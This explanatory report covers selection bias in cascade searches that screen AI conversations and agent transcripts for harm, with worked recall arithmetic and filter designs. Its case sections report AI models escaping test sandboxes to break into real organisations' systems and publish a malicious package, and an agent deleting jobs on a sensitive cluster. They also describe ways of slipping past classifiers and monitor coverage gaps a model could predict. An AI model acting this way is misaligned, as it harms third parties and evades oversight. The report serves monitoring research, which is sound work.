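# Selection bias when cheap AI filters screen safety data before stronger review

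## How a staged search works and where it loses cases

A staged search, or cascade, is a way of finding rare records in a collection too large to read closely. A cheap filter reads everything and discards most of it. A stronger, more expensive AI model reads what is left, and people usually check what it flags. Companies that run AI systems use cascades to search conversations, documents and the transcripts of agents (AI models that carry out tasks with tools). They look for a particular kind of harm, such as a chatbot confirming a user's delusions or an agent deleting files without permission.

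A staged search finds only the cases that every filter lets through, and filters do not miss cases at random. A team that counts its finds will undercount the harm. If it also treats them as typical, it may misjudge what the harm looks like, because whole kinds of cases can be entirely or almost entirely missing. This selection bias is easy to overlook because the evidence for it is in discarded records that hardly anyone reads.

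### Why teams search in stages

Serious harm is rare in ordinary traffic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) rated about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe problem, in which the model confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information, appeared in 0.076% of them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a similar rate for agents. In a simulation of 50,319 internal coding tasks, the GPT-6 Sol model drew 42 flags for misbehaviour of severity 3 or higher, a rate of 0.083%. Some cases are far rarer. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity tests in which a model had reached the open internet, and found four (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

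At rates like these, almost everything a strong model reads is harmless, and reading it takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that reason through a written policy before they classify a message. OpenAI found such models hard to run on all of a platform's content, so in domains such as biology and self-harm it uses small, fast classifiers to select what the reasoning models read. In some launches, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing power. Human reviewers are even scarcer. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to search.

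A staged search puts a cheap filter before a stronger reviewer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Viola and Jones on detecting objects in images. In the Gemini work, the cheap filter is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A probe backed by an expensive language model gave a better trade-off between cost and error than either alone, although the error bars for most settings overlapped. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra apply two tiers to all conversations: a fast classifier that looks for sensitive topics, then a model that reasons about what it receives. Sharma and colleagues used the same design for research. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened 1,499,397 conversations, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the 110,233 that got through, about 7% of the total.

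### One search, worked through

Suppose a company holds 10 million conversations, and 1,000 of them are harmful in the sense its safety team is studying. The prevalence, or share of all conversations that are harmful, is then 1 in 10,000. In practice, nobody knows this number in advance.

The first stage scores every conversation and escalates (passes on to the next stage) those above a threshold. In this case it escalates 200,000 conversations, 2% of the collection, including 800 of the harmful ones. Its recall, the share of harmful conversations that it escalates, is 80%. Its precision, the share of escalated conversations that are harmful, is 800 out of 200,000, or 0.4%.

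A precision of 0.4% is acceptable in a first stage, though it would be far too low for a system that banned users. The filter has raised the share of harmful records from 1 in 10,000 in the original collection to 1 in 250 in what the second stage reads, a fortyfold increase.

The other 9.8 million records form the discard set. It contains the remaining 200 harmful records, 1 in every 49,000. A team that checked a thousand discarded records at random would have about a 98% chance of finding nothing at all, and could easily conclude that its filter was fine. (There are better ways to measure recall.)

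In this example, a second stage catches 90% of the harmful records it receives, and human reviewers recognise 95% of those that reach them.

| Stage | Harmful records reaching it | Recall on those records | Caught | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| Second stage | 800 | 90% | 720 | 80 |
| Human review | 720 | 95% | 684 | 36 |

The search ends with 684 cases, an end-to-end recall of 68.4%. The recall of a cascade is the product of the recalls of its stages, here 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95. Together the three stages miss nearly a third of the harmful cases, even though each stage misses at most 20% of those that reach it.

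The multiplication is guaranteed to be correct only if the team measures each stage on the harmful records that reach it. Suppose the team tests the second stage on all 1,000 harmful records, and it catches 900. If its 100 misses are all among the 200 records that the first stage discards, it catches all 800 that it receives, and the two stages together have a recall of 80%. If the misses are all among the 800 that the first stage escalates, it catches only 700, and the combined recall is 70%. The product, 72%, is right if the two models' misses are unrelated, but there is usually no reason to assume they are.

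Multiplying the published recall of each stage often doesn't give the recall of the whole search. The system card for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* reports a recall of 0.960 for the first tier of its biology monitor and 0.838 for the second. Their product is about 0.80, but this isn't the monitor's recall. The first figure is the share of biology-related content that a topic classifier recognises, on data resembling production traffic. The second is the share of dangerous content that a reasoning model recognises, on deliberately difficult examples labelled by biologists. To calculate the monitor's recall, one would need the share of dangerous content that the first tier passes to the second, which neither figure measures.

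### What a later stage can repair

The 200 harmful records in the discard set never reach the second stage, so improving that stage cannot recover them. Even with a flawless second stage and reviewers, the company would find at most 800 cases. Raising the second stage's recall from 90% to 99% would find about 68 more cases. Raising the first stage's recall from 80% to 90% would find about 85 more, if the later stages performed as well on the newly escalated records as on the old ones. That assumption is probably optimistic, because records that barely pass the first filter are likely to be hard for the next model too.

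Precision, unlike recall, can rise with each stage, because a later stage can remove false alarms that the previous one let through. *Agentic Security* (2026), on using language models to probe computer systems for weaknesses, gives an example in which 5% of candidate findings are real. The first stage catches 90% of the real findings and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, which gives a precision of 0.14. The second stage catches 85% of the real findings it receives and wrongly flags 10% of the others, which raises precision to 0.57 but lowers recall from 90% to 76.5%.

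Even the gain in precision depends on the two stages making different mistakes. *Agentic Security* argues that models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, even with different prompts. In the extreme case, the second stage repeats the first stage's verdicts and adds only delay. Shared weaknesses also raise the second stage's recall on the records it receives, because the first stage has already discarded the cases that the second would have missed. A team may then take high second-stage recall as a sign that the whole search works well, when it is partly a result of losing the difficult cases earlier.

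Adding a low-compute filter can sometimes improve a system's accuracy. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put various filters in front of a large classifier that detects requests for help with biological weapons. At some settings, the pair slightly outperformed the large classifier on its own. They think this happened because the two models' errors were uncorrelated, so a lenient first stage removed many more would-be false alarms than true cases. But this holds only when the first-stage threshold is low enough, and they tested it on a fixed set of examples. Someone who learns how to make the filter certain that a request is harmless can keep that request from reaching the large classifier.

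### Why cost favours a strict first stage

The cost of a two-stage search, per record, is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of running the first stage on one record, c₂ the cost of running the second, and f the share of records that the first stage escalates. Cunningham and colleagues use this formula with f counting harmless records only, because they assume that harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic. In the running example that is a good approximation, as 199,200 of the 200,000 escalated records are harmless. *CascadeFilter* (2026) gives a version for three stages, in which each record adds the cost of every later stage it reaches. The thresholds determine which records those are.

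Take a first stage that costs a thousandth as much as the second, which is the illustrative figure Cunningham and colleagues use for a probe against their largest model. Running the second stage on everything would take 10 million expensive readings. The cascade takes the equivalent of 210,000: 10,000 for the first stage and 200,000 for the escalated records. That is about 48 times cheaper. (Their own two-stage classifiers cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance on the test data.)

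About 95% of that remaining bill comes from escalation. If the team raises the threshold until only 100,000 records pass, the bill falls from 210,000 to 110,000. The formula doesn't count the additional harmful records that the higher threshold discards. The team can see the saving on its invoices, but it can't see the loss until someone labels discarded records. *CascadeFilter* has the same problem. Its method can calculate cost from how records move through the stages, but it needs labels from the strongest model to measure accuracy. It therefore searches for the cheapest thresholds that still meet a target accuracy.

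It can also be sensible to keep the first filter strict. The second stage in the example reads 250 records for every harmful one it receives. Suppose that doubling the escalated set to 400,000 would recover half of the lost cases. Recovering those 100 cases would require 200,000 more readings, or 2,000 per case, eight times the old average. A team with a fixed budget might do better to use it for something else. That depends on how bad it is to miss a case and whether the team has already seen many cases like the ones it would recover.

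The recall lost for a given saving depends on how well the first filter ranks records. *WebOverlay* (2026) reports a discouraging case, in which a cheap detector screened 2,364 web pages for overlays (pop-ups and banners that cover the page) before a better detector ran. To keep every overlay, the first detector had to forward 98.9% of the pages. At a threshold that forwarded 46.7%, it kept 69.0% of the overlays, which is not much better than discarding pages at random. *WebOverlay* recommends running the better detector on every page where a missed overlay would damage later work, and keeping the cascade for peak load. The invented filter in the running example ranks records far better, capturing 80% of the harm in 2% of them.

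### Losing cases by type

So far the 200 lost cases have been interchangeable. Now suppose that 800 of the 1,000 harmful conversations are explicit, meaning the harm is in the wording, and 200 are implicit, meaning a reader has to infer the harm from context. The first stage catches 95% of the explicit cases and 20% of the implicit ones. It therefore catches 760 explicit and 40 implicit cases, or 800 in total, so overall recall is still 80%.

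But only 5% of the harmful records the team finds are implicit, compared with 20% of all harmful records. Of the 200 harmful records in the discard set, 160 are implicit.

By contrast, a filter that catches 80% of each type finds 640 explicit and 160 implicit cases. The count is too low, but the mix is right, and anyone who knows the recall can divide by 0.8 to recover the true numbers, 800 and 200. Dividing the biased search's counts by 0.8 also gives the correct total of 1,000, but splits it into 950 explicit cases and 50 implicit ones. Knowing the overall recall is therefore not enough to correct the mix when a filter misses one type more often than the other.

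For any number of types, the share of type k among the found cases is

share found = pₖ × rₖ / R

where pₖ is the type's true share of the harmful records, rₖ is the recall for that type, and R is the overall recall (the sum of p × r over all the types). A type is over-represented by the factor rₖ / R. For implicit harm this is 0.20 / 0.80, a quarter, which turns a true share of 20% into a found share of 5%. If every type has the same recall, the factor is 1 and the mix comes out right, however low that recall may be.

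There is good evidence that real filters have unequal recall across types of case, though the types differ by setting. Sharma and colleagues checked their screener by running both stages on all of 5,000 conversations with user feedback. The screener discarded 78.4% of the conversations overall and 12.07% of those that the stronger model rated moderate or severe on any of their measures. It discarded mild cases more often than serious ones, which suits a study of serious harm, but a ratio of mild to severe cases calculated from the conversations that passed the screener would be wrong. The 12% figure also calls for caution because the reference labels, the judgments treated as the truth when a filter is scored, came from the second-stage model rather than from people. The feedback sample was also evidently a different sort of traffic from the main study's, where the screener discarded about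 93% of conversations.

Whether a filter catches a case depends on how familiar the case is as well as how severe. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, studied fast models that decide which web requests a slower system should examine for attacks. They removed one family of attacks at a time from everything used to fit the fast model, then measured how much of that family it escalated while escalating no more than 5% of harmless requests. One detector, ModernBERT, escalated between 50% and 81% of path-traversal attacks (attempts to reach files outside the folders a website exposes), depending on the training run. When its training data included that family, it escalated nearly all of the same requests. A filter of this kind misses more of the attacks its designers had no examples of, which are presumably the ones researchers most want to find.

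Borderline cases are another weak point. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, relays a result from OpenAI's system card for that model. A classifier meant to spot misbehaviour at the third of four severity levels caught 20 of 21 clear transcripts, but 69% once OpenAI widened the set to 63 borderline ones. The first figure is rough because it rests on only 21 cases, and a true recall below 80% would not be surprising. Still, the drop fits a classifier that does best on obvious examples.

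Later stages can add to the distortion without any visible change in their recall. If the second stage catches 700 of the 760 explicit cases and 20 of the 40 implicit cases that survive the first stage, it has found 720 out of 800, the same 90% as before. If the human reviewers then recognise 95% of each type, the company finishes with 665 explicit cases and 19 implicit ones. End-to-end recall is still 68.4% overall, but it is 9.5% for implicit harm.

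## Deciding which records to search

The running example assumed that the company had only 10 million conversations. Suppose it has another 2 million that the search cannot reach. The company deletes some of them within a day, its filter cannot open the files in others, and its contracts with business customers bar it from searching the rest. If those 2 million include 500 harmful conversations, the true total is 1,500. The 684 that the search finds are then 46% of all harmful conversations, not the 68% calculated earlier.

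The 10 million conversations are the search frame, the set of records that the search could reach at all, before any filter ran. Recall over everything the company holds is

overall recall = share of harmful cases inside the frame × recall inside the frame

or 1,000/1,500 × 0.684 = 0.456. The frame contains 83% of the conversations but only 67% of the harm, because harm is more common outside it in this example. A team could check all 9.8 million discarded records by hand without learning of the 500, since the discard set holds only records that the first stage read.

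### The search that Anthropic had to widen

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic started looking for similar events in its own capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access". Within a day Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model got into the systems of real organisations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

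Anthropic had selected the 141,006 runs because it believed the model could have got online in them. It used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides what to look up and open, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic later wrote that this search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and was going to investigate the incidents. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes the missed transcripts as a separate batch. If that is right, the January run was not among the 141,006, and reading those more carefully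 would not have found it.

The omission affected the dates as well as the count. In July Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April, so the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote in a letter of 2 September that they had gone undetected for roughly three months. The January incident, discovered in August, had gone undetected for about seven. Casar also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. Without that information, nobody outside the company could have noticed that a batch was missing. The figure of 141,006 was also easy to misread. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi took it as the number of times that a model had unintended internet access, but Anthropic had written only that the models could have obtained it.

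After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, reinforcement-learning environments (tasks on which models train) and the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts). The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

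The wider search covered about 3,400 times as many records but found no new serious incidents, whereas the one overlooked batch had contained one. For this kind of harm, knowing which test environments had a live connection was evidently more useful than searching more records. Widening the search also changed the apparent rate from six runs in 141,006, or 1 in 23,500, to seven runs in 481 million (the fourth incident added one), or 1 in 69 million. This makes the problem look nearly 3,000 times rarer, mostly because the wider search included so many transcripts from settings where nobody had found such an incident.

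Anthropic's four incidents also leave out some of what went wrong. The phrase about severity allows for milder cases, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes some of them. A check of recent internal evaluations found models using misconfigured sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without compromising any outside system. The four also exclude an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Counting such incidents across all testing of Claude models therefore also requires the records of outside testers.

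### What four out of four proves

The wide search found all four known positives, the harmful cases that Anthropic had already identified by other means. This result alone does not show that the search's recall is close to 100%.

Four cases are too few for that. If the search catches each incident with probability r, and the four are independent random draws from all incidents, it catches all four with probability r⁴. A 95% lower bound on recall is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%:

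r⁴ = 0.05, so r = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

Finding all four known incidents is compatible with a search that misses half of all incidents, since such a search would still find all four about one time in 16. When a search finds all n known positives, the 95% lower confidence bound on its recall is 0.05^(1/n). Reaching a bound of 90% takes 29 known positives, and reaching 95% takes 59.

Even 47% is too generous here, because the four incidents were nothing like a random draw. All of them happened in tests built by one outside partner, Irregular, and in all of them a misconfiguration had left the internet open. If incidents with so much in common are found or missed together, they amount to a single draw, and the lower bound drops to 5%. (One could instead count the seven runs and get a bound of 65%, but four of those runs were repeats of one evaluation and attacked the same company, so they add very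 little.)

They were also easy to notice. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. One model scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Another published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Transcripts like these presumably contain many public addresses. A filter would have much less evidence to detect a run where a model contacted one outside machine once.

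Finally, Anthropic knew about the four before it ran the wide scan. All four involved the internet, and the first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it would have been surprising if the scan had missed them.

The test was still worth running. If the scan had missed one of the four long, noisy transcripts that Anthropic knew were there, it would have exposed a serious fault, such as a missing folder or a program that failed on long files. A pass makes such faults less likely. Estimating recall, however, requires known positives found independently of the search, for example through a victim's complaint. Anthropic had none, as the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Network logs would be another source, because they record connections whether or not they appear in the transcript. Casar asked whether anyone had collected such logs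 for the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them.

### What a search for addresses cannot see

A filter that looks for network addresses can miss a model that gets online without writing one. For example, a command that installs a software package by name may contact a public registry whose address is stored in the installer's settings. If the connection runs through an internal relay, the transcript may show only a private address. Logging software also sometimes cuts long outputs short, which may remove the address. Anthropic gave IP and web addresses only as examples of what its first stage looked for, so the scan may have covered some of these cases.

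Other harm doesn't involve the internet. thezvi relays an incident from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report in which an employee, whose AI use the company was not monitoring, gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting further agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident, which is how people noticed. A scan for public addresses isn't designed to escalate a transcript like this one. Finding no more cases of internet access is therefore weak evidence about how often agents are reckless inside the company's own systems.

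A transcript that contains an address must still pass the second stage, and a model's stated reasoning can mislead the monitor that reads it.

### Traffic without flags

A team that searches only the alerts from an earlier system will miss records from any traffic for which that system was switched off. Anthropic disclosed a large example in its Risk Report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes it in detail. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, those classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

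The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off the blocking and, with it, the logging of flagged traffic. For eleven months, a search of the classifiers' flags would have returned nothing from these platforms, whether or not any of the 50,000 contractors had misbehaved.

The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn from the period, without first applying a cheaper filter. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from deliberate attempts to find weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is much better evidence than an empty list of flags, but the model read only what people typed, so it could have missed an innocuous question that drew a dangerous answer.

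Anthropic published an earlier Risk Report in February, while the gap was still open, and now writes that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. It also sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which seems right given that it overlooked a gap that lasted eleven months across 133 million exchanges.

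### Leaving records out on purpose

Most frames also have deliberate gaps, which do less damage if the team knows each record's inclusion probability, the chance that the team draws it for review. A team that reads a random quarter of some traffic, for example, can multiply what it finds by four to estimate the total. Traffic that the team never samples has an inclusion probability of zero, so the team can't estimate what is in it this way.

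Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's AI use contains both. Two monitors read the traffic after the fact. The Risk Report, as quoted by thezvi, gives this coverage for most internal users:

| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Model outputs with extended thinking, from the most common agent software | All |
| Other outputs with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% |
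| Prompts and outputs from the most common coding agents, where a tool call might have an impact | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Any traffic, as an extra check | 0.02%, not consistently |
| Some non-coding use, and some employees | None |

An incident in the 25% group is 125 times more likely to reach a monitor than one in the 0.2% group. If the team doesn't account for this when counting alerts, it will conclude that nearly all incidents come from coding agents. But random sampling does prevent a misbehaving model from identifying which records someone will read, although Anthropic concedes that a model with enough situational awareness could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage.

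Evaluations were monitored even less. Anthropic wrote in its 31 August post that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of the evaluation transcripts afterwards. All four incidents occurred in third-party evaluations.

Research samples have similar gaps, usually for reasons of privacy or convenience. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave. Most of their experiments used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, which users can choose when they don't want a conversation kept in their history, and traffic from employees, Enterprise customers, the API and the coding agent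 Codex. They also dropped conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process. They disclose these exclusions and say their rates best represent "this filtered slice of production traffic".

It is hard to say whether such exclusions raise or lower a measured rate. People with something to hide may well prefer Temporary Chats or opt out of data sharing, in which case the sample will understate deliberate misuse. Excluding attachments removes cases where the harmful material is in an uploaded document. But business traffic might contain less harmful material than the rest, and leaving it out would then make the overall rate look too high. These are guesses, and testing them would require data from outside the sample.

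### Keeping an account of the frame

Before setting a threshold, a team can list every source of records it knows of, including those it will not search. The invented company's list might look like this.

| Source | Conversations | Searched | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | 10,000,000 | Yes | |
| Temporary chats | 900,000 | No | Deleted within a day |
| Chats with attachments | 600,000 | No | Filter cannot open the files |
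| Business accounts | 500,000 | No | Contracts forbid it |

The counts should come from outside the search, such as from billing records or server logs. If the servers handled 12 million conversations and the table accounts for 11 million, a batch is missing. A source of unknown size still gets a row in the table. It also helps to list the number of existing flags beside each source, because 133 million exchanges without a single flag in eleven months would have stood out. For tests by outside partners, the equivalent check compares the number of runs each partner carried out with the number of transcripts in the search.

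The team also has to choose which unit to count and sample. Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven runs. Its feedback platforms produced 133 million exchanges and 1,197 flagged transcripts, but dividing transcripts by exchanges does not give a meaningful rate because they are different units. The unit also affects which records a sample contains. Williams and colleagues drew user turns at random, so a conversation with 40 eligible turns was 40 times as likely to supply a given draw as a conversation with one.

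Every exclusion needs a reason and, where possible, a guess at its effect. If the 2 million unsearched conversations are as harmful as the rest, at 1 in 10,000, they contain 200 cases, and the company's 684 finds are 57% of the total. If they are five times as harmful, they contain 1,000 cases, and the share found falls to 34%. Reading even a few thousand of the chats with attachments by hand would show whether something was badly wrong there, but not much more, because harmful chats are so rare.

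The recall figure can then be reported with the population it applies to: "68% of the harmful conversations among ordinary chats, excluding temporary chats, chats with attachments and business accounts". The stages it covers should also be stated. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. These two rates can differ widely. According to thezvi's account of the August Risk Report, the second stage of Anthropic's internal monitoring cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real attacks that the first stage had caught.

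## Choosing the first filter and what it passes on

Once the company has settled the search frame, it needs a filter cheap enough to run on all 10 million conversations. The running example assumed a filter that escalates 2% of conversations and catches 80% of the harm. How close a real filter comes to those rates depends mostly on what it reads and how the team decides which records to escalate.

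### Five kinds of filter

The cheapest filters look for fixed words or patterns, such as the network addresses in Anthropic's scan. They cost almost nothing to run, need no training examples, and let anyone see why a record was escalated. But they rely on exact characters, so they miss harm phrased in other words and escalate harmless text that happens to match. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) used 14 patterns to recognise chatbot refusals. On 250 harmless questions, the patterns flagged three responses as refusals, but one was a normal answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties. People can also evade patterns on purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a forbidden question into pieces, hide the pieces in separate functions of a computer program, and ask the model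 to reassemble them, so a search for the whole phrase finds nothing.

An embedding filter compares texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts on similar subjects. A team can embed every record once, embed a description of the harm, and escalate the records closest to it. Later searches can reuse the record embeddings. However, closeness mostly measures topic. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki, 2026) compared several filters on three collections of 10,000 documents. Grouping documents by embedding was fastest on easy queries, where the answer followed the topic, but slow on queries that depended on particular words. A conversation in which a chatbot confirms a delusion has much the same topic as one in which it disputes the delusion, so an embedding filter would probably rank the two close together.

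A small trained classifier learns from labelled examples which features of a text tend to accompany the harm. It can detect more than topic, but what it detects depends on those examples, as the path-traversal attacks showed. It is also only worth using if it is much smaller than the second stage. In one system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first stage was about a third of the size of the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. By the cost formula, that system uses 1/3 + 0.10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounts for 77% of what it uses.

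Probes avoid most of that computation because they read activations that another model has already produced. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a linear probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. This comparison assumes that the model is running anyway. To probe an archive of old transcripts, a team must feed the text through the model again, unless it saved the probe's scores at the time.

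*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result for a probe. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and checks whether an agent is helping with cyberattacks. When set to flag at most 5% of a challenging set of harmless transcripts, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. Running the probe on an additional processor slowed the system's output by only 0.6%. The comparison may overstate the probe's advantage, because the probe was trained on labels made by the same procedure as the test labels. That procedure also left a passage unlabelled when the labelling model could not settle on a verdict, so the results exclude the most ambiguous passages.

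A probe scores each token, and how it combines those scores strongly affects what it misses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a linear probe trained only on short prompts averaged its scores over the entire prompt. It missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, because a short harmful request barely moves the average. Another probe, also trained only on short prompts, used the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens and missed 3%.

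The most flexible first stage is a small language model with a written instruction, because a team can change what it looks for by rewriting the prompt. Its score is usually the probability it gives to answering "yes". However, it has to process every record in full, which limits the saving. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini is more than 15 times cheaper than GPT-4o. At a ratio of exactly 15, no threshold could make the cascade more than 15 times cheaper than the large model alone. A small language model is also not always the more accurate filter. In the Gemini work, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the attacks in long prompts and wrongly flagged a quarter of the harmless security questions that resembled attacks.

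Any of these filters can fail if it reads too little of the record. Anthropic's older safeguards read the user's prompt and the model's reply separately, and attackers got past them by having the model answer in riddles or code words that made sense only alongside the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaced them with a classifier that reads both together. The rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by about half, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000, although a rate based on two cases is very uncertain.

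### Anthropic's study of probes as first stages

Cunningham and colleagues, whose 2025 study supplied the cost formula, trained the first stages they compared on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half of the prompts were attempts to get information about building biological weapons.

| First stage | Illustrative cost, as a share of the guarded model | Detection when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
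| Probe with a running average, taking its peak | 0.1% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on the last token of an added question | 3% | About the same as the running-average probe |
| Final layer of the model, retrained | 4.25% | Close to a classifier costing 25% |

The running-average probe and the retrained layer worked best as first stages and produced the more than tenfold saving mentioned earlier. The cost figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential.

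A pair of classifiers outperformed the large one alone at some settings, and uncorrelated errors could explain how. Suppose the large classifier alone would wrongly flag 10,000 of the company's harmless conversations, and a lenient first stage discards half of all harmless conversations and 1% of the harmful ones. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the first stage removes 5,000 false alarms and 1% of the true cases. The team can then lower the large classifier's threshold until false alarms return to 10,000, and may well gain more true cases than the 1% it lost.

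A classifier had already filtered part of the test set. Of the roughly 6,500 harmful prompts, about 4,000 came from a fixed list of dangerous questions rewritten in various ways. The other 2,500 came from people attacking an earlier system, and the study kept a prompt only if the classifier had judged the model's reply to be harmful. The measured recall therefore excludes successful attacks whose replies the classifier missed, and these could well be among the harder ones to detect. The bias may be modest, because the classifier judged replies, whereas the filters under test read only prompts.

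### Similar scores, different rankings

A first stage only has to put the right records above its threshold, and it can fail to do so even with a good general accuracy score. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives an example from selecting training documents for a language model. To find web pages rich in facts, Yandex had a large model label several hundred thousand pages, then trained two classifiers on the labels, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The two had similar classification scores but ranked pages very differently, especially those that the larger classifier scored above 0.8. Adding these pages to the training data produced the most consistent gains on benchmarks, so the smaller classifier had been rejecting some of the best material.

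Running the larger classifier on everything would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. Yandex instead built a cascade that passes only about 5% of the collection to the larger classifier. Its early stages favour recall, and the cascade keeps about 95% of the relevant pages while using less than a tenth of the compute. "Relevant" presumably means that the larger classifier would label the page relevant, since nobody could have read the whole collection by hand.

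Yandex looked for missing pages because its model kept failing questions that web pages could answer. It retrieved useful pages for those questions and found only 35% of them in its training collection. Another 41% had never entered the raw collection, and the filters had discarded the remaining 24%. More useful pages were therefore lost outside the frame than to the filters, though the filters kept only 35 of every 59 useful pages that reached them, or 59%. A safety team could run the same check with harmful cases it learned about from complaints.

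### Two cascades in production

Anthropic's later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, puts a linear probe first. The company ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges. The system used about an eighth as much compute as the earlier two-stage system and a fortieth as much as the single classifier that read prompt and reply together. The compute formula explains the eightfold saving. The probe uses almost no compute, so the total falls from 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything to about 5.5%.

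In this system, the second stage's final score is 55% the probe's score and 45% the larger classifier's. An only mildly elevated probe score can therefore hold down the final score of a harmful exchange, even after the probe has escalated it.

Neither the 5.5% nor the 0.05% measures how much harmful traffic the probe discards. For the earlier two-stage system, Anthropic chose a first-stage threshold that flagged the vast majority of examples from its own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards). It then paid people to attack, and they found one serious vulnerability in the newer system in about 198,000 attempts. That is strong evidence that the newer system resists determined attackers, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary harmful traffic the system catches.

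Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini use two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and harmful if it is above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a probe backed by Gemini 2.5 Flash had lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and sent roughly 8% of prompts to Flash.

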